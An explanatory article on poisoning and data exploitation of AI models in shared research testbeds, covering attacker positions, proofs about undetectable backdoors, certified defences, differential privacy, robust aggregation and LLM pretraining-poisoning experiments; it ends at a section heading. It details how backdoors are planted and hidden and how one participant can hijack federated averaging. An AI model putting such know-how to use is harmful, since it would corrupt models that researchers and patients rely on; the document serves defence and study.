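# Protecting AI training data and models against poisoning and data exploitation in shared research environments

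## Shared research environments and how their data and models can be attacked

A shared research environment, or testbed, is a collection of computers, datasets and models that several independent groups use under one operator. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) often needs more computing power and data than one university laboratory can afford, and governments have begun to build testbeds at national scale. Sharing creates a security problem. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from its training data, so anyone who can change the data can change the model, and anyone who can query the finished model may be able to recover some of the data. In a testbed, the people who could do this include other research groups and the suppliers of files those groups bring in.

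Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Data exploitation means using access to a model or platform to learn or take data that its owners did not mean to disclose. Both can happen while a model is still in development. Evidence about them comes from mathematical proofs, laboratory experiments, security tests on working systems and reports of real incidents. These kinds of evidence support different conclusions. For example, a proof holds only under its assumptions, and a laboratory experiment can show that an attack works but not that anyone has used it.

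### Three forms of testbed

The broadest shared research environments are national computing resources, such as the United States' National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation (NSF). Its design comes from the NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), a plan Congress requested. The task force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years and wanted at least one machine able to train a model with a trillion adjustable parameters. NSF opened a pilot in January 2024 and had supported more than 800 research projects by September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. NSF says the contributors include 13 other federal agencies and 28 nongovernmental partners, which supply computing time, datasets, software and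 ready-made models.

No single organisation owns NAIRR's machines. The task force advised that partner organisations run the hardware and deliver it as a service, while a central body manages access. That body now exists. NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, according to UC San Diego Today's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026). In a case like this, "one operator" means one coordinating body, with system administrators at many sites.

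Secure data enclaves are a more closed form, a controlled computing environment for records too sensitive to hand out, such as patient files or confidential government statistics. Approved researchers analyze the data inside the enclave, the raw records stay there, and the operator reviews what leaves. At an NSF-funded workshop to plan national AI resources, researchers reported that sensitive datasets are very hard to share across institutions. Gil and Jha (2024), in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*, describe this as a severe limit on the use of such data for AI research. The NAIRR Task Force planned a secure zone of one or more enclaves beside an open zone with lighter rules, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead the current work on the secure zone. Enclaves face a difficulty specific to AI, because researchers want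 to take out the models they train inside, and a model's parameters may carry traces of the records that stayed behind.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, built Dioptra, a testbed for measuring how well AI systems perform, including under attack. Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues (2021), in *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation*, describe a modular design in which a researcher can swap one dataset, model, attack or defence for another. NIST's *Motivation* attributes this design to the number of possible combinations. Ten attacks, ten defences, five models and four datasets already make 2,000 experiments. Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022) reports that NIST showed the first version to a federal advisory board in July 2022 and intended it for researchers, analysts and developers, and eventually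 for consumers who want to check a product's assessment.

An organisation can install the Dioptra software for a single team or for many users who share and reuse each other's components. With many users, it has the security problems of any shared environment. NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform*, the agency's public record of the software from 2024, lists user authentication as present and access controls as "coming soon". A multi-user platform needs both, because authentication establishes who a user is and access controls determine what that user may open or change.

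### Why sharing matters

In a shared testbed, one altered record can reach every group that trains on the common dataset, whereas a laboratory that trains only on its own data is exposed only to its own bad records. The NAIRR Task Force proposed an "AI data commons" in which researchers would contribute, document and correct datasets, perhaps in return for preferential access to computing. It would also have accepted partial datasets for others to complete. This is a sensible way to get good data, but it lets more people introduce errors or malicious changes that end up in somebody else's model. That risk makes provenance, a verifiable record of where data or a model came from and what anyone has changed in it since, especially important in shared environments.

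Research groups reuse models as well as data. Most academic teams can't afford to build a large model from scratch, so they download an existing one and adapt it. If the original contains a hidden flaw, the adapted versions may inherit it, and the teams that made them may have no reason to look for it.

Researchers also share hardware. CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine* describes Nexus, a new machine in Atlanta with at least 90% of its capacity open to researchers across the country through peer-reviewed applications. Drug discovery, robotics and energy projects may all run on it. Each user, with its own account and files, is usually called a tenant. The operator has to keep tenants apart even though they use the same processors, storage and network.

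Files from outsiders come in by all these routes. A group may bring a dataset it collected from the web, a model from a public site, or a software package by an author unknown to anyone at the testbed. Dioptra can import existing packages written in Python, the main programming language of AI research, because the platform would be much less useful without them. Some model file formats can also carry code that runs when a user opens the file, even if the file appears to contain only numbers.

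Some of the harmful material in a testbed is there for good reasons. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a project at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette in which researchers used NAIRR computers to test whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code. The task force wanted NAIRR to quarantine datasets with legal or ethical defects and to keep an archive of retired ones for study. An operator therefore has to identify poisoned data and corrupted models and keep them out of ordinary training, rather than simply ban them.

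### An example testbed and its training pipeline

In a simplified, invented example, twenty research groups share a testbed. Each has contributed 50,000 records, some from its own work and some from outside sources, to a common dataset of one million. Every record is a short clinical note labelled "urgent" or "routine", and the groups want a model that sorts new notes. The testbed has a model registry, where any group can upload or download models, and one cluster of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in AI. The groups use the cluster for this common project and for private projects.

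A model is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Training is a search for weights that make the function's answers fit the examples. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that make the average error

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

as small as possible. Here n is the number of notes, xᵢ is the text of note i, yᵢ is its label, f_θ(xᵢ) is the model's answer, and ℓ measures how wrong that answer is. An attacker who changes some of the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) poisons the data. An attacker who changes θ directly, by tampering with the weights, the model's files or the updates that produce them, commits model poisoning.

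The pipeline begins with collection. Groups gather notes from hospitals, older studies and public sources, remove duplicates and convert everything to one format. Whoever controls a source controls part of the dataset, even without an account on the testbed. People, or sometimes another model, then label each note with the correct answer. An attacker at this stage can change only the answers and leave every text intact, so a reviewer who reads the texts for signs of tampering may well miss the attack.

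Pretraining is the first and most expensive round of training. A language model typically learns general language skills by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous, mostly unlabelled collection. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular job, in this case sorting clinical notes. The twenty groups would probably download a pretrained model and do only the fine-tuning themselves, and they might not do all of it on the cluster. Gil and Jha report that researchers often test new methods on laboratory machines before scaling up on larger campus clusters, and that they often fine-tune smaller models on individual computers. Data and models therefore leave the testbed and come back, and the operator does not see what happens to them in between.

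Federated learning is a variant for groups that cannot pool their records. Each participant trains on its own data and sends only a model update, a set of proposed changes to the weights, to a central server that combines the updates. The server therefore cannot inspect the training records, and each participant can change the shared model in every round.

Storage is an easily overlooked point of attack. Datasets, half-trained models and finished models sit on disks between stages, sometimes for months, and a person with permission to change those files can alter a dataset after its reviewers have approved it. The last stage is release. A group may publish the weights, so that anyone can run and examine the model, or it may keep them private and offer an interface that accepts a note and returns an answer. Publishing the weights discloses much more, but an interface also discloses some information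 with every answer.

### Attacks that write and attacks that read

The policy memo *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022) gives an early list of these threats. It proposes that NIST set up a facility to evaluate the AI models that federal agencies buy to serve the public, and it names three hostile tactics: tampering with training data, changing the training environment so that a model learns the wrong lesson, and extracting a model to expose underlying classified or sensitive data. The first two alter the resulting model, so an attacker needs some means of writing to the data or environment, whereas extraction needs only some means of reading. The memo contains no experiments and concerns models that agencies procure, not research groups on a shared machine, but this distinction carries over well, as does one of the proposed remedies. Agencies would have to submit each model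 with what is effectively a provenance record, stating who designed the model, what data trained it, and how, when and where the developers obtained that data.

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make a model perform worse on everything. An attacker might randomly swap labels in all the records they can reach. Ordinary testing reveals the damage, because accuracy falls on notes held back from training. But the drop alone gives an operator little indication of the cause, since models also fail for innocent reasons. Huang cites medical devices that detected collapsed lungs very accurately at one clinic and less well at another, where the patients were different.

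Targeted errors are harder to notice. The attacker wants the model to fail on particular inputs and work normally elsewhere. Suppose that 200 honest notes in the example dataset mention a certain rare drug, most of them labelled "urgent", and that an attacker controls 500 records. The attacker writes 500 notes that mention the drug and labels them all "routine". These are 0.05% of the million records, but they are 500 of the 700 notes about the drug, or 71%. The share of the whole dataset that an attacker controls can be a poor guide to the attacker's influence on a rare subject. (Whether a trained model actually follows such a local majority is a question for experiments. The count shows only why it might.)

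Ordinary testing would probably miss the result. The drug appears in about 0.02% of unpoisoned notes, so a test set of 10,000 would contain about two of them, and a model that got both wrong would lose 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. If the true accuracy is 95%, the standard error of an estimate from 10,000 notes is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.22 percentage points, which is about eleven times that loss. To detect the problem, a tester would have to check notes about this drug specifically, and would first need a reason to suspect it.

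A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a word or pattern. In the example, a model with a backdoor might sort every note correctly until one contains an odd phrase, and then answer "routine" whatever else the note says. A tester or patient may come across a targeted error by chance because it affects inputs that occur naturally, but a backdoor's trigger can be something no honest user would ever type, so a clean test set of any size may fail to reveal it. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the data or by altering the model itself.

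Some attacks extract information without changing the model. Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given record was in its training data. This can be harmful even if the attacker already has the record. For example, if all the training notes came from a clinic for one disease, membership reveals the diagnosis. Training-data extraction recovers actual training records from the model. Model extraction uses a model's outputs to copy its weights or behaviour. A group might lose years of work this way. An attacker with a good copy can also probe it without the operator's query limits or logging. Some data exploitation involves no model, since a user with excessive file permissions can copy the dataset directly.

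NIST's classification makes similar distinctions but also includes evasion attacks, which manipulate inputs to mislead a trained model. Evasion is a separate problem because it does not require influence over training.

Differential privacy can help defend against both data exploitation and poisoning. It sets a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the result of a computation. Researchers developed it to protect the people in a dataset, but the same limit also restricts what a single poisoned record can do. This protection weakens as the attacker's records increase in number, so it matters how many records a given attacker could plausibly control.

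### Four attacker positions

That number depends on the attacker's position. Four positions cover most possibilities in a testbed, and in the example they give the attacker quite different powers.

| Position | What the attacker can write | What the attacker can read |
|---|---|---|
| Outside data supplier | Only what a group imports: web text, datasets, pretrained models, software packages | Public information and released models |
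| Contributing member | Its own records (50,000 of the million), its uploads to the registry, its updates in federated learning | The common dataset, unless an enclave restricts it; models in the registry |
| Fellow tenant | Its own jobs and files; another group's only if permissions or isolation fail | Its own files; another group's only through the same failures, or through indirect signs such as timing on shared hardware |
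| Insider with operator rights | Datasets, labels, weights, software and usually the logs | Nearly everything on the platform |

The outside data supplier has no account and often does not know which testbed will use the material. If one group took 1% of its 50,000 notes from a website, the website's owner controls 500 records, the same number as in the drug example. The supplier cannot watch the training and can check whether the poison worked only by trying the released model. A supplier of executable files can do more, because the code runs on the cluster with the permissions of the user who opened the file.

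A contributing member has a legitimate account and permission to add material. A dishonest member who supplies 5% of the dataset could write a hundred times as many poisoned records as that website owner. The member can also study the honest records first and tailor the poisoned ones to them. In federated learning, the same member supplies one in twenty updates every round. However, a contribution made under a known name can be traced if the operator keeps provenance records.

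A fellow tenant runs jobs on the same machine as the project under attack but has no part in that project. In the example, each of the twenty groups is a fellow tenant with respect to the private work of the other nineteen. A fellow tenant is not supposed to have any power over other groups' data, but whether that holds depends on how well the operator has separated the tenants. A single directory that everybody can write to may be enough to let a fellow tenant act as a contributor to another group's project.

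An insider with operator rights can bypass most technical checks. Screening contributed notes does not stop an administrator from editing the dataset afterwards, and a log is weak evidence against someone who can rewrite it. Gil and Jha found that many academic AI research groups set up and manage their own clusters, with graduate students doing the system administration. The workshop's participants objected to the waste of research time and did not discuss sabotage. But the arrangement also means that one student may contribute data, train models and hold the administrator's password, with nobody else checking the machine.

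These categories are defined by level of access, so an outsider who steals that student's password gains operator rights, however well the testbed checks imported data.

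## What mathematical proofs say about poisoning and detection

A proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried yet, which no experiment can do. It starts from assumptions about what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows and how the learner trains, and its conclusion holds for every attack that fits those assumptions. A testbed operator therefore has to check a theorem's assumptions against what attackers in the testbed can actually change and know.

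### Poisoning as a two-level optimisation

A skilled poisoner plans for the learner's reaction, since training will fit the weights to the honest and poisoned records together. Let D be the honest data, P the attacker's records, L the training error defined earlier, and A(θ) the attacker's gain from a model with weights θ. The attacker's problem is then to

choose P to maximise A(θ*), where θ* minimises L(θ) on D and P together.

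The inner minimisation is ordinary training and the outer maximisation is the attack. In the rare-drug example, A would be the share of notes about the drug that the model labels "routine". The problem is hard because the attacker can influence θ* only through training, so the attacker has to work out the result of training again for every change to P.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) gave an early and influential solution in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible. Their attacker adds one point with a false label, and the gain A is the model's error on a separate validation set. The trained model changes smoothly when the point moves a little, so the attacker can calculate which direction raises the error fastest, move the point slightly that way, retrain the model and repeat.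 They tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, using 100 training images. In the runs they present in detail, a single point raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. In the optimised image, the bottom of a 7 straightened until it looked more like a 1.

This method finds a good attack but not provably the best one, because the error has many local peaks and the search may stop at any of them. It also assumes the attacker knows the training data. Biggio and colleagues call that generally unrealistic and suggest a real attacker would use a substitute dataset from the same source. In a testbed, the assumption is quite realistic for a contributing member, who can usually read the shared dataset, but a website owner would need a substitute.

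One point among about 100 is 1% of the data, which would be 10,000 notes in the example testbed's dataset. However, a few bad records can be enough to poison a model even when the dataset is large. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned record can plant a backdoor in linear models and in a common type of neural network, even if the attacker doesn't know the individual honest records. In earlier theory, the attacker had to either poison a large fraction of the data or know all of it. The proof does not cover whether a filter would notice the record, and a record with that much influence may well look unusual.

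### Undetectable backdoors and who does the training

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some attackers can plant backdoors that an operator cannot detect by testing the model. In their setting, a client such as a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. An honest company runs a procedure called Train, while a dishonest one runs Backdoor, which returns a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the company can reverse the classifier's decision on any loan application by making a tiny change to it, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

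The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the output of Backdoor from the output of Train. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model. The definition has a weaker and a stronger version, which differ in what the tester may examine.

The attack uses digital signatures and works on any classifier when the tester has only black-box access, meaning they can only submit inputs and read answers. Anybody can check a digital signature, but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce one. The dishonest company adds a signature checker that runs in parallel with the original classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and it takes over the output if the signature is valid. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input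 on which the altered model differs from the original. Examples of working triggers do not help an outsider make new ones. The result assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. However, this construction does not hide the checker from somebody who reads the weights.

A white-box tester sees the model's architecture, weights and training data. The main result against this tester covers a narrower class of models, called random Fourier feature networks, which have one hidden layer with randomly drawn weights and learn only the output layer. The dishonest company runs the correct algorithm on the client's data but draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden periodic pattern. Telling this distribution from an honest one is as hard as solving certain problems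 about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems for encryption meant to survive quantum computers. This backdoor's key is easier to steal than the signature version's because it is a fixed change added to the input, which anyone can recover by comparing one altered input with its original.

Later papers extend the white-box result, each under its own condition. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers any training method, provided the honest developer also obfuscates the finished model, scrambling its internal workings without changing its answers. Research groups do not normally release obfuscated models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no algorithm can detect, however much computing power it has. In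 *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), the attacker alters the weights of an existing model, and the result has to be indistinguishable from a chosen reference collection of clean models. That collection need not match what any particular training algorithm produces, so a tester who knows how one laboratory's honest models normally look might still be able to detect the change.

In all these results, the attacker either trains the model or handles the finished weights. A data supplier can do neither, so they cannot choose the random numbers or attach a signature checker, and have to rely on an honest learner learning the backdoor from examples. Goldwasser and colleagues thought poisoning would probably not meet their definition, because statistical methods can detect the traces it leaves.

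*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more general reason. If the rule separating triggers from ordinary inputs enters training only through the labels of poisoned records, then honest training learned the rule from those records, and a defender can learn it too. The theorem therefore rules out a perfectly hidden backdoor of this kind, but an ordinary one can still be hard to find. The defender needs access to the weights and as many labelled examples of triggers as the attacker used, and an operator who has not yet found any poisoned records does not have those examples.

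In a testbed, anyone who uploads a model to the registry is in the trainer's position, as are outside suppliers of pretrained models and insiders. Fine-tuning a suspect model doesn't reliably clean it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that every neural network has a slightly larger equivalent that gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot change at all. A group would notice if fine-tuning had no effect on a model, but most natural versions of the signature backdoor also survive further training. For models trained on its own cluster, an operator can instead supply the random numbers itself and require a cryptographic proof that the training ran as specified. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training does, and this approach doesn't help with models that someone else has already trained.

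### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method builds on an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n, where results wrap around as on a clock, and gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, a user can draw a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it again to add the two results. The u cancels out. After many repetitions with different values of u, the majority answer is almost certainly correct, even if x + y was among the faulty inputs, because every input to the program was randomised.

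A similar method works for a model whose correct answers lie close to a linear function. The defender picks two other inputs on a straight line with the suspicious one, chosen so that each, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. The model is probably right about both, so the defender extends the line through its two answers to predict the third, repeats the procedure, and takes the median. This needs no clean training data, and the number of queries to the model does not grow with the number of input features, but the method magnifies errors. To guarantee a prediction within a given margin, the basic version needs a model whose usual error is smaller than that margin by a factor of 20 times the number of features, or 2,000 for 100 features.

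Goldwasser and colleagues extend the approach to polynomials and to functions with a few dominant components, such as shallow decision trees. For functions with a few dominant components, the defender can rebuild an entire clean model, but needs correctly labelled samples, which an operator with a poisoned shared dataset may not have.

The method assumes nothing about how the attacker built the model, but it makes the strong assumption that the correct answers follow a simple pattern of a known type and that the defender knows how inputs are distributed. No such pattern is known for sorting clinical notes into "urgent" and "routine", for example. The proof shows that undetectable backdoors can sometimes be removed, but it does not give an operator a way to clean a language model, and the paper describes the result as preliminary evidence for future defences.

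### Certificates from partitioned training data

Data suppliers are easier to defend against, because an operator can limit each record's influence. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k separate parts and trains one model on each. It assigns each record to a part using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns the record's content into a number. The k models then vote on every new input.

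The guarantee follows from counting. The assignment of a record depends only on the record itself, so inserting or deleting one changes a single part, a single model and at most a single vote. If the leading label has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, an attacker who makes r insertions or deletions can at worst move r votes from the first to the second. The leader still wins if n₁ − r is greater than n₂ + r. It also wins at equality if the tie rule favours it. The prediction is therefore safe for

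r ≤ ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋,

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose the groups added a third label, "unclear", and 100 models voted 70 for "urgent", 20 for "routine" and 10 for "unclear". Twenty-five changes could close the gap of 50 by each switching one vote from "urgent" to "routine", leaving a tie at 45. The prediction therefore tolerates 25 insertions or deletions if ties go to "urgent" and 24 if they go to "routine". Altering a record counts as a deletion and an insertion, which may affect two parts, so the prediction tolerates 12 altered records under either tie rule.

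The operator does not need a clean dataset to apply this guarantee. If the voting margin on the possibly poisoned data is wide enough to survive any r changes, then undoing r changes would not alter the answer either. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not have fooled the models without poisoned training data. The guarantee holds however skilled the attacker is, but it requires fully repeatable training, so Levine and Feizi sort the records and fix the random seed for each model.

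The main drawback is lower accuracy, since each model is trained on only 1/k of the data. The system did well on handwritten digits, which are easy to classify. With 60,000 training images and 1,200 models, it classified 95.85% of test images correctly, and at least half of the test images had certificates for 448 or more insertions or deletions. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs, 50 models reached only 70.16% accuracy, with a median certificate of nine changes. Using 250 models cut accuracy to 55.65% and the median certificate to five. More models allow larger certificates in principle, up to k/2 changes, but poorly trained models disagree with one another, which offsets this gain.

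A variant for attackers who can change only labels loses much less accuracy, because every model can learn from all the unlabelled images and needs only its own share of the labels. On the same photographs, 1,000 models kept 89.02% accuracy with a median certificate of 392 changed labels. This variant would suit a testbed whose operators trust the text of its notes but not the people who label them.

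The trade-off may be hard to avoid. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the certificates by reusing each record in several models. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general upper limit on how much poisoned data any learner can tolerate. Partitioning comes within a constant factor of that limit if the individual models learn from data as efficiently as possible. Nobody has proved the conjecture in general.

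More recent work tries to certify training without splitting the data. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a certificate for unmodified training that is both sound and complete, meaning that it certifies every prediction that poisoning cannot change and no others. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers poisoning, the removal of records after training and differential privacy in one framework, which it suggests combining with partitioning. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) certifies against backdoors using measures of the distance between probability distributions. Exact mixed-integer methods have to account for every possible outcome of training. Such problems are generally hard to solve, so these methods are an unlikely choice for large language models at present.

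### What differential privacy limits

Partitioning confines a record to one model. Differential privacy instead limits each record's influence by adding random noise during training. Formally, a training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

A smaller ε means a stricter limit. With δ = 0 the guarantee is called pure. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) applies this guarantee to poisoning by changing the dataset one record at a time. Each step multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kε).

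For ε = 0.1 and 20 changed records, the factor is e², or about 7.4. If training on unaltered records has a 1% chance of producing a model that mishandles the rare drug, an attacker who changes 20 records can raise that chance to at most about 7.4%. The bound is useful mainly for outcomes that are unlikely without an attack, because the same factor applied to a 20% chance gives a limit of 148%, which rules nothing out. To make an outcome twice as likely, an attacker must change at least seven records, because ln 2 / 0.1 is about 6.9.

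Ma and colleagues show that under pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, no attacker can hit a target perfectly if honest training would miss it. If δ is above zero, a finite number of changes to the training data might be enough.

The same definition limits membership inference, since an attacker who asks whether a record was in the training data is trying to distinguish D from D′. The attacker's true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ, a bound that Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019) use in *That which we call private*. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, an attacker who wrongly labels 5% of non-members as members can identify at most about 5.5% of members, which is barely better than guessing.

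Researchers often summarise an attack by its advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Erlingsson and colleagues bound this advantage by 1 − e^(−ε) + δe^(−ε), or 9.5% in this case. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives a later bound of (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1), or 5.0%. Some cases reach this bound, so no lower one can hold in general. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) shows that if half of the candidate records are members, the attacker's accusations are right at most 52.5% of the time.

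This privacy guarantee holds for every dataset, so it protects an honest record even when the rest of the data is poisoned, as *Truth Serum* (2022) notes. The guarantee is weaker for a person who appears in several records. A patient who appears in 20 notes is protected at 20ε rather than ε, by the same multiplication that helps the poisoner.

An ε of 0.1 is demanding. Even with ε = 1, a simple classifier that Erlingsson and colleagues tested on shopping records kept only 14% of the accuracy of its non-private version, and with ε = 10 it kept 71%. At ε = 10, the theoretical bound doesn't rule out an attacker identifying every member of the training set at a 5% false-positive rate, although the attack they tried identified 7.8%. A large ε therefore guarantees almost no privacy, but it doesn't mean the model leaks badly.

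### Combining updates in joint training

In federated learning the server usually averages the participants' updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that one dishonest participant can control that average completely. Let V₁ to Vₙ₋₁ be the honest updates and U the result the attacker wants. The attacker sends

Vₙ = nU − (V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁).

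The honest updates cancel in the sum, and the average of all n updates equals U. Suppose 19 of the 20 groups propose to raise a certain weight by 1 and the attacker wants to lower it by 1. The attacker sends −39, so the total is −20 and the average is −1. Giving the groups different fixed shares in the average does not help, because the attacker can account for the shares when calculating its update. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the other updates, but a single enormous update would ruin the average even without that knowledge.

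Two attackers can defeat a server that chooses the update closest to all the others. One sends an extreme update that drags the centre of the group away, and the other submits that new centre. Blanchard and colleagues therefore designed a rule called Krum, which ignores distant updates. The operator first chooses f, the number of dishonest participants to allow for out of n in total. For each update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. It then applies the update with the smallest total and discards the rest.

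Krum requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of groups and f is the number that are dishonest. With 20 groups, f can be at most 8. Each update then has ten neighbours, and at least two of them must be honest, so a malicious update can be selected only if it stays near honest ones. With f = 9, that minimum drops to zero and the argument no longer holds.

The second condition is much harder to meet. The honest updates must be independent draws from one distribution, and the true gradient, the direction that reduces the error, must be large compared with their scatter around it. The required ratio depends on n and f. By the paper's formula, 20 groups need a gradient about 6.5 times the typical scatter with one attacker and about 28 times with eight. The scatter shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so going from one attacker to eight would take batches about 19 times larger.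 Gradients also shrink as training approaches its goal. The stated tolerance of eight attackers in 20 groups is correct, but a real project might satisfy the conditions for it only early in training, if at all.

Groups with different patients send updates drawn from different distributions. For this case, *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) proves an error bound for a slightly modified Krum that scales with how much the honest groups' updates differ. With f attackers among n participants, the bound's constant is 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)), or about 6.3 for one attacker among 20 and 18 for eight. Larger differences among honest groups make it easier for a malicious update to pass as an unusual but legitimate one. *Fall of Empires* (2019) proves that under certain conditions attackers can make Krum step in the wrong direction. In a ten-participant experiment in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial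 Lens* (2018), Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds.

### Which assumptions hold in a testbed

Partitioning and differential privacy limit the damage per record, while Krum limits it per participant. This distinction matters a lot in the example testbed, where one attacker may own a website that supplied 500 notes to one group and another may be a member that contributed 50,000.

| Guarantee | 500 notes from a website | 50,000 notes from a member |
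|---|---|---|
| Partitioning into 1,000 models | Covers an input only if all 1,000 models agree and the tie rule is favourable | None |
| Pure differential privacy, ε = 0.1 | Factor of e⁵⁰, no practical limit | Factor of e⁵⁰⁰⁰, no practical limit |
| Krum with 20 groups | One bad group, if only one used the website | One bad group |

To tolerate 50,000 inserted records, partitioning would need at least 100,000 models, each trained on about ten notes. An operator would do better to count contributors instead of records and train one model per group. The voting argument works equally well, and a dishonest group then controls one vote in 20 however many records it supplies. Four or five dishonest groups, depending on the tie rule, could not overturn a vote of 15 to 5. However, if only one hospital has experience of a condition, its model will probably be outvoted on it. Differential privacy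 can also treat a group's whole contribution as one record, but the noise then has to hide 5% of the dataset.

Counting contributors works only if nobody can pose as several of them. A testbed that checks applications and issues accounts can prevent this far better than the open web can. However, separate groups do not always have separate sources. If nine of the 20 groups import notes from the same poisoned website, they exceed Krum's limit of eight even though none is dishonest. Similarly, if all 20 groups fine-tune the same pretrained model, a backdoor in it may affect every vote, and a certificate for the fine-tuning data does not cover it.

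All these defences also need an honest party to assign the partitions, draw the noise or combine the updates. Blanchard and colleagues assume a reliable server. Ma and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything about the noise except the values drawn. An insider with operator rights can break either assumption. Without touching the training records, an administrator who controls the random-number generator could undo the limit on poisoning and plant an undetectable backdoor in a random Fourier feature network.

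## Experiments that poison training data and shared training

The certificates and privacy bounds above limit the effect of a given number of poisoned records, but they do not show how many records an attacker needs to corrupt a real language model. To find out, researchers deliberately poison a dataset, train a model on it and compare that model with a clean one. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest pretraining experiments of this kind at the time. They found that a simple backdoor needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents in a small dataset as in one many times larger. Earlier researchers had often described such attacks by the percentage of the data that the attacker controlled.

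### Earlier experiments

BadNets, an early and much-cited backdoor attack from 2017, targeted image classifiers. The poisoned model kept its normal accuracy on clean inputs, which makes such backdoors hard to detect, according to *CARVY-FL* (2026). Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, attacked the fine-tuning stage that teaches a language model to follow requests. Souly and colleagues report that as few as 100 poisoned examples made the T5 model treat a phrase the attacker chose as negative.

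Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, moved the attack to pretraining and tested whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters and tried four attacks, which aimed to make the model do one of the following: produce gibberish, change its factual beliefs, comply with harmful requests, or reveal its instructions. Three of the four attacks persisted measurably when 0.1% of the data was poisoned, and the gibberish attack persisted at 0.001%.

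These percentages made large models look fairly safe. For poison to make up 0.1% of 260 billion training tokens (a token is a word or part of one), a developer would have to miss 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. But developers normally train larger models on more text, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount. Their experiment could not show whether the percentage or the number of poisoned documents mattered.

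An experiment by Alber and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025) is closer to the example testbed, which contains clinical notes. Like the rare-drug attack, this one needs no trigger. Replacing 0.001% of a model's training tokens with medical misinformation made the model more likely to repeat medical errors, but it still scored as well as a clean model on the standard tests for medical language models.

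### Pretraining with a fixed number of poisoned documents

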